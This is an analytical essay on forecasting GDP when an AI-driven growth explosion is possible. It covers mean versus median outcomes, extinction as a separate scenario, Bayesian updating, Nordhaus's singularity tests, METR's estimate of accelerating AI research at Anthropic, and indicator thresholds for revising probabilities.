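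The error is small when the paths are close together. Applying the economists' scenario probabilities to their growth rates for the late 2040s (2.0, 2.8 and 3.5 percent) gives output of 1.9 times today's after 25 years, whether one averages the growth rates before compounding or the output levels afterward. The difference rarely matters in official forecasts, which may be why it is easy to overlook.

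With a singularity, even the mean's growth rate depends on the horizon.

| Horizon | Median output | Mean output | Growth equivalent of the mean | Part of the mean from the fast path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.2 | 1.7 | 5.6% | 36% |
| 25 years | 1.6 | 11 | 10% | 87% |
| 50 years | 2.7 | 912 | 14.6% | 99.7% |

Over a long enough period, the mean grows at the rate of the fastest path, however unlikely that path is. The mean is also very sensitive to the least certain numbers in the forecast. Halving the probability of the fast path lowers the 25-year mean from 11 to 6.3. Increasing the fast path's growth rate from 20 to 30 percent a year raises the mean from 11 to 72.

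The median has the opposite weakness. It stays at 1.6 while the probability of the fast path rises from zero to 49 percent, then jumps to 95 when that probability passes 50 percent.

The fast regime could start in any year, as on Growiec's dated paths. If growth has a 2 percent chance each year of switching from 2 to 20 percent, median output after 25 years is still 1.6 times today's. The 75th percentile is about 10 times today's output, the 90th about 42 times and the mean about 12 times. The switch has about a one in ten chance of happening within the first five years, and those cases account for more than half of the mean. A forecast can report these percentiles to show readers how lopsided the outcomes are.

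### When the mean is infinite

If output becomes infinite before the horizon on any path, even one with a probability of one in a million, mean output is infinite regardless of the other paths. A forecaster can avoid this by stopping the path at a growth threshold and reporting the date, as in the section on dated scenarios. Capping output also keeps the mean finite, but the cap then determines the mean. If a path with a 1 percent probability reaches a cap of 1,000 times today's output, it adds 10 times today's output to the mean. If the cap is 100,000 times today's output, the same path adds 1,000 times today's output.

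Mean future output can be infinite even without a singularity. When a statistician estimates the variability of growth from a limited number of years, a standard method gives the logarithm of future output a distribution with fatter tails than a bell curve. The probability of extreme outcomes then falls too slowly, as output rises, for the mean to be finite.

The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem with climate change in 2009. Scientists have too little data to know exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so the probability of warming falls only slowly as one considers more extreme amounts. An extra dollar is also worth more to people the poorer they are. Weitzman showed that under these conditions, the expected value of one more guaranteed dollar in the future can be infinite. He concluded that the answer depends on how one treats the worst outcomes,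 about which the data contain almost no information, and not that society should spend everything it has on the climate.

William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only if the tails are fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, it would also justify unlimited spending to avoid tiny risks from asteroids or anything else that might end civilisation, yet in everyday life people accept small risks of death for modest benefits. Robert Pindyck pointed out that if the possible loss has a limit, fat tails no longer determine how much to spend, and thin tails can justify spending just as much.

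The replies show that the infinity doesn't come from the climate itself. But a single average is still unreliable, because it depends on where the analyst sets the limit.

When a singularity forecast accounts for how much people value extra consumption, very good outcomes dominate the average less and very bad ones dominate it more. In the Ramsey rule from the section on interest rates, θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If θ is 2 and everyone shares the output equally, people would value the earlier gamble between 2 and 20 percent growth the same as a guaranteed rise in consumption to 1.8 times today's level. The figure would still be 1.8 if the fast path led to infinite output.

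Adding a 1 percent chance that consumption falls to a hundredth of today's lowers the equivalent guaranteed level to 0.65, so people would rather keep what they have now. The same chance of a fall to a thousandth lowers the equivalent level to 0.09. (The choice of θ matters here too, because with θ at 1, infinite output would make the gamble infinitely attractive.) A forecaster who prepares figures for a decision about AI should therefore work at least as hard on the bad outcomes as on the size of the boom.

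### Extinction as a separate branch

Human extinction is too widely discussed to leave out. O'Neill and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 percent of computer scientists gave at least a 10 percent chance to catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI, such as extinction. But extinction doesn't fit into an output forecast, because GDP could follow completely different paths after it.

If everyone dies and all production stops, GDP is zero. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from the slow path in the example to this outcome lowers mean output from 11.0 to 10.9 times today's level, so a one in 20 chance that everyone dies lowers mean output by less than 1 percent. If machines instead keep producing after everyone dies, and output grows at 20 percent a year, the same shift raises mean output to 15.7 times today's level, so mean output can rise when human extinction becomes more likely.

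GDP per head doesn't solve the problem, because calculating it when nobody is alive means dividing by zero. Leaving out scenarios in which everyone dies gives average income among survivors, which can rise because the people who would have lowered it are dead. GDP per head can also mislead when some people survive a catastrophe. In the official production function, with a capital share of one third, losing nine tenths of the population while all the buildings and machines remain usable would roughly double output per head.

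Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter growth of −100 percent if human economic activity ceased. That works if all production stops, but it is awkward if machines keep producing. Percentiles can also leave out the −100 percent answer if extinction is less likely than the lowest percentile reported. A forecast should therefore give extinction its own probability, with no GDP figure, and should report population separately for catastrophes that fall short of extinction.

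The forecaster also has to combine the yearly chances consistently. Suppose that each year a singularity has a 2 percent chance of beginning and extinction from other causes has a 0.5 percent chance. The chance that neither has happened after 25 years is 0.975^25, or 53 percent. The remaining 47 percent splits 4 to 1, in proportion to the yearly chances, which gives a 37.5 percent chance that a singularity comes first and a 9.4 percent chance that extinction does. Calculating each chance separately gives 40 and 12 percent, which counts some worlds twice. The forecaster then has to estimate how often a singularity itself ends in extinction. If that happened in one case in five within the 25 years, it would add 7.5 points to the chance of extinction, almost as much as the 9.4 points from all other causes.

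### What to report

A forecast that includes a singularity needs the probability of each regime, the path within each, and the median. The next table gives an invented example for 2051, starting from 2026. The regimes don't overlap, so explosive growth that ends in extinction before 2051 counts only as extinction.

| Regime | Probability | Path | Output in 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend growth | 70% | 2 percent a year | 1.6 times 2026 |
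| Faster but steady growth | 15% | 2 percent a year until 2035, then 5 percent | 2.6 times |
| Explosive growth | 10% (plausible range 3–30%) | Growth passes 30 percent a year between 2035 and 2050 | No figure after that date |
| Extinction | 5% | With or without a singularity first | No figure |

Median output is 1.6 times its 2026 level, whether output after extinction is counted as zero or as enormous. The forecast includes no average. If a budget office insists on one, it should average only the first two regimes and state that it has excluded the rest. That average is 1.8 times the 2026 level and covers the 85 percent of cases in which an average is meaningful.

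The range given with the 10 percent probability is as important as the number itself. It comes from the dispute about how capable AI affects growth, and a reader who sides with the economists can use the lower end. The median would stay at 1.6 even if the probability of explosive growth were raised to 30 percent and that of trend growth cut to 50 percent, so the probabilities have to appear next to the median.

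Each regime also needs a definition that can be checked afterwards. For explosive growth, it could be "US real GDP, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis first publishes it, rises more than 30 percent in a calendar year", whereas "a singularity begins" is too vague to check. The forecast should record who estimated each probability and when, since some of the AGI forecasts in this section moved by more than a year within three months.

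## Checking the forecast against new data

A forecaster who gives explosive growth a 10 percent chance needs a rule for changing that number when new data arrive. The standard one, Bayes' rule, works with odds. A 10 percent chance means odds of 1 to 9, and each observation changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × chance of the observation if explosive growth is coming / chance of it otherwise

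Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth a 10 percent probability, and GDP then grows normally for two more years. Normal growth until 2028 might have a 90 percent chance if explosive growth is coming, probably in the 2040s, and a 97 percent chance if it isn't. The forecaster's probability then falls from 10 to 9.3 percent. If output instead grows by 10 percent in one year, which might have a 20 percent chance in the first case and a 0.1 percent chance in the second, the probability rises from 10 to 96 percent. Normal growth barely changes the forecast, and a year of 10 percent growth may come too late to be useful. Good indicators differ a lot between the two cases and move early.

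### Nordhaus's tests

The best-known attempt to find such indicators is Nordhaus's 2015 working paper. In his model, firms combine labour with "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves very quickly. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, firms spend a growing share of their money on information capital, and growth accelerates. In his simulation, where information capital improves by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year, his definition of a singularity, when capital's share of income passes 80 percent.

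He then asked what US data would look like if this were happening.

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | US data up to 2012–2014 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts towards products whose prices fall fastest | Shifts slightly away from them | Negative |
| TFP growth | Rises | Slightly lower after 1990 than before | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100 percent | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
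| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | Fell 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s, then 0.5 percent | Negative |
| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Fell 0.2 percent a year after 2000 | Negative |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100 percent | Up from 4.6 percent in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012 | Positive |
| Real wages | Grow faster and faster | Grew 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s, then 1.1 percent | Negative |

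(The 4.6 and 10.1 percent add his figures for information-processing equipment and intellectual property.)

Even the two positive results imply that the singularity is far in the future. If capital's share keeps rising at the same pace, it reaches 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus warns that housing and measurement problems may explain much of the rise. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock.

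Nordhaus changed his tests before his article appeared in a journal in 2021. In a January 2017 revision, he no longer counts consumer spending as a route to a singularity, because a shift in spending can only raise growth to the rate of the fastest-improving industry. He also adds a direct test of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which he puts at about one, an ambiguous result. The review that Jones and Tonetti cite has a mean estimate of 0.3, which would make the result negative. Of the six tests in the revision, four are negative or ambiguous and two are weakly positive.

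Poor measurement of output could hide an acceleration, but it has little effect on the capital share and the information share, which use actual spending and income. For the other tests, Nordhaus argued that the error is small, but one of his calculations is wrong. In the 2015 paper, he assumed that consumers' purchases of information technology are 2.5 percent of GDP and that statisticians understate productivity growth in that category by 10 percentage points a year. He concluded that overall productivity growth is understated by 0.025 points, but 2.5 percent of 10 points is 0.25. That would be a noticeable error when TFP is growing by about 1 percent a year, although Nordhaus considered the 10 points an upper bound. He made a better argument in the 2017 revision. If businesses were getting much more out of information technology than the statistics show, TFP would be growing rapidly in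 the industries that use it, and he found no broad rise of that kind.

A more serious limitation is that the tests cover only one route to a singularity. As Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes, growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model has no feedback from better machines to faster research, so an explosion that began inside AI companies could leave every test negative until other firms used the results. The capital share test could also miss an acceleration, because in Jones and Tonetti's accounting, growth can reach 10 percent a year with a stable capital share if machines take over tasks fast enough.

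### Two of the tests with recent figures

The productivity test still shows no sign of a singularity. According to St. Louis Fed figures, total factor productivity has grown 1.11 percent a year since the launch of ChatGPT, slightly below its historical average of 1.23 percent. Growth has picked up more recently, but generative AI probably contributed little to the increase.

The information capital test gives a stronger positive result now than it did for Nordhaus. Investment by the five largest US technology firms was about 1.2 percent of US GDP in 2025 and is forecast to be about 2.4 percent in 2026. With a capital stock worth three and a half years of GDP, this investment adds about 1 percent to the stock over the two years. If all of the investment counted as information capital and none wore out, information capital's share of the stock would rise by about half a percentage point a year,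 five times as fast as between 1960 and 2012.

That overstates the change, because some of the money goes abroad or into land and buildings, and chips wear out within years. Even if the share rose by half a percentage point a year, it would take well over a century to reach 80 percent. Spending that kept doubling would make a difference. It would reach about a third of GDP by 2030, so either the doubling stops soon or the economy changes radically. But investment reflects what companies expect from AI, and they may be wrong. A bubble would also produce a boom of this size, so the boom should raise the probability of explosive growth only moderately.

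### The pace of research at Anthropic

Evidence from inside an AI company is more directly relevant to the research feedback. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluation group, examined whether AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's own models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

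The main measure combines many tests into one index of capability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

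The evidence for this speedup has several weaknesses. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the tests are analysed, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. That could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas a lot of research consists of deciding what to try. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't check it.

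Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, with AI developing its own successors, less than a year away. He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But this extrapolation uses only two growth rates, just like the three-point fits to world output. The same method can fit a hyperbola to these two rates. The midpoints of the two periods are 16 months apart, and if the pace has risen by a factor m, the curve reaches infinity 16/(m − 1) months after the second midpoint, which is in April 2026.

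| Pace compared with the earlier period | Date at which the curve becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 2.9 times | Around the end of 2026 |
| 1.9 times | Late 2027 |
| 1.4 times | Mid-2029 |
| 1.1 times | 2039 |

All four values come from METR's own range of analyses, so the data are consistent with a singularity anywhere in a 13-year span, or with none at all. (Any such date would be for AI capability, not for GDP.) The pace could have doubled because each advance in AI had begun to speed up the next, or because AI had given researchers a large one-time boost. The pace should keep rising if the returns to software research are above the threshold for an explosion, but level off and then fall as ideas get harder to find if they are below it. Two more assessments with the same method would provide much better evidence of which case applies than this one does.

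Suppose a doubled pace had an 80 percent chance if explosive growth is coming and a 40 percent chance otherwise. A forecaster who initially gave explosive growth a 10 percent chance would raise that to 18 percent after seeing the pace double.

### Why GDP can stay flat for years

AI can improve twice as fast while TFP growth stays below its historical average, because people still use AI for very little of the economy's work. With the starting values that Korinek and colleagues use for mid-2026 (AI can affect 14 percent of work, and people use it for a tenth of that), their formula from the section on dated scenarios puts the total rise in TFP so far at

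0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.0034

or about a third of a percent. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, that is 0.1 points a year, no larger than the gap between the recent and historical averages. If AI became able to affect twice as much work tomorrow and people kept using it for a tenth of that, TFP would rise by only another third of a percent. If people used today's AI for 60 percent of what it can do, the gain would be 2 percent. Over the next few years, productivity therefore depends at least as much on adoption as on the progress METR measured.

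Flat GDP data over the next few years will be poor evidence against a singularity. Adoption takes time, and afterwards the scarce tasks limit the gain, as they did with computers.

GDP can also rise before AI makes anybody more productive, because companies are building data centres. A forecaster who sees strong growth should first subtract the extra investment in data centres, net of imported chips and equipment, and check whether TFP has risen too.

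### How soon could an observer tell?

If AI research began to explode, recognising it would take time. Li and colleagues calculate how long, using a model in which discoveries arrive at random. Each discovery multiplies capability by the same factor, and higher capability makes the next one arrive sooner. They take the strength of this feedback, an exponent of 0.39, from Chan and colleagues' central estimates.

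Since the discoveries are random, the model gives a distribution of dates. If each improvement raises capability by 10 percent, the explosion comes after 17 months on average, with a 90 percent range of 13 to 21 months. If improvements are rarer but each doubles capability, the range is 10 to 32 months. The range stays just as wide in proportion to the time left, because each improvement restarts the same process at a faster pace.

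Suppose an observer records when each improvement arrives and wants to know whether progress is speeding up or steady. The observer accepts a 5 percent chance of error in either direction. The calculation has three steps.

- Each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by 0.39 × ln(1.1) = 0.0372, so the next one comes about 4 percent sooner on average.
- For a 5 percent error, the bell curve gives z = 1.645.
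- The number of improvements needed is approximately (12 × z²)^(1/3) / 0.0372^(2/3) = 3.19 × 8.98, or about 29.

The exact answer is 30. At a steady rate, 30 improvements would take 18.6 months, but with the feedback they take 11.4 months on average. That leaves about 5.6 of the expected 17 months. The next table shows how the size of the improvements changes the result.

| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Average time to collect them | Average time left |
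|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | About 8 days |

Small steps provide many data points early on, whereas with large steps the evidence comes just before the end. It would therefore help to track many small advances in AI research as well as major model releases.

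As Li and colleagues say, these numbers illustrate the model and aren't a forecast, and nobody knows how large a typical improvement is. They also made the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer sees every improvement and knows both the normal arrival rate and how strong the feedback would be. If the normal rate is unknown, they suggest, without a proof, that the observer needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. That would be 46 in the 10 percent case, with about three months left. Real observers have much cruder data. For example, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its researchers' AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday. Li and colleagues point out that this measures activity, and that nobody can convert it directly into research effort.

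Uncertainty about the strength of the feedback matters more than the random timing of discoveries. Using a published range for the returns to software research, Li and colleagues estimate a 74 percent chance that the feedback is strong enough for an explosion. In those cases the median wait is 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite because the feedback may be only just strong enough, so a forecaster should report the median date and a range, not the average date.

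Organisations that need time to respond should link their plans to the speed of progress rather than a date. If a response takes 12 months and should be ready before the explosion with 95 percent certainty, then in the version with doublings the organisation has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, when it would already be too late to start.

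### A review procedure

Indicators should cover every stage from AI research to economic output, since they will probably move at different times. The thresholds in this example are invented, but a forecaster could start with similar ones.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Threshold for a review of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress, all developers | 1.4 times the pace before October 2025 | Above 2 times, and still rising a year later |
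| Time between generations of AI models | Months | Halves within two years |
| Investment by the five largest technology firms | 2.4 percent of GDP | Above 5 percent |
| Labour share | About 60 percent | Falls by more than 1 point a year for two years |
| TFP growth | 1.11 percent a year | Above 2.5 percent a year over three years |
| GDP growth | Near its trend | Above 7 percent in a year, except after a recession |

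The second row is there because Ord proved that a finite-time singularity requires the time between rounds of improvement to shrink towards zero. The labour share threshold is about twice the pace at which Nordhaus found capital's share rising. It is also close to the fall of 1.1 points a year in Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario. In their "extreme" scenario, the labour share falls by more than 4 points a year.

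Forecasters should decide on the thresholds, and how much crossing each one would change the forecast, before they see the data. Otherwise they can too easily dismiss a surprising number afterwards. People may still dispute whether a threshold set in advance has been crossed. Anthropic had an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. It helps to define the threshold narrowly enough for an outsider to apply it, and to have an outsider do so.

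AI tests also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Progress may appear to level off only because a test has no questions left that are hard for the models. Before switching to a new test, a forecaster should therefore run it alongside the old one for a while.

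A forecaster using a list like this can easily count the same evidence several times. Faster progress on tests, more code written by AI and longer running times for AI agents all come from the same change. If each doubled the odds separately, a 10 percent probability would rise to 47 percent, but if they are treated as one piece of evidence that doubles the odds once, it rises to only 18 percent. It is also easy to forget how often false alarms occur. If six independent indicators each have a 5 percent chance of crossing their thresholds by accident in a given year, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one does. The forecaster should look more closely after a single crossing, but make large revisions only when indicators from different parts of the path agree.

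GDP needs special care because the figures arrive late and then change. The first US estimate for a quarter comes out about a month after the quarter ends, and later revisions can move its annualised growth rate by a percentage point or more. Ordinary fluctuations cause a longer delay. Suppose annual growth typically varies by 2 points around its average, and the forecaster again accepts a 5 percent chance of error in either direction. The number of years needed to recognise a new average is

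(3.29 × 2 / change in growth)²

with the change in percentage points. A rise from 2 to 15 percent would be clear from the first annual figure. A rise from 2 to 5 percent would take about five years to confirm, and a rise from 2 to 3 percent would take 43. GDP can therefore confirm explosive growth quickly, but it is almost useless for recognising the mild acceleration that might precede it.

Forecasters should save every version of the data and the forecast, and check each forecast against the data release named in its definition. They should also check whether their past forecast revisions mostly went in one direction. Someone who expects next year's data to raise the probability should raise it now, so good forecasts move up about as often as down. The Metaculus date for general AI moved 30 years closer in six years, which suggests that its forecasters reacted too slowly.

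Earlier forecasts should also be scored. One option is the logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives explosive growth a 10 percent chance scores 0.1 if it doesn't happen and 2.3 if it does. A forecaster who uses a conventional error band, and so gives it a chance of one in ten billion, scores almost 0 in the first case and 23 in the second. On average, the first forecaster does better if the true chance is above about 0.5 percent.

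Scoring a forecast only in 2050 would be too late to improve it, so forecasters should also give probabilities for events in the next year or two, such as whether each indicator will cross its threshold. They should score forecasts about AI separately from forecasts about its economic effects. The record so far suggests that forecasters have been too cautious about AI and roughly right about its economic effects, and a combined score would hide that difference.
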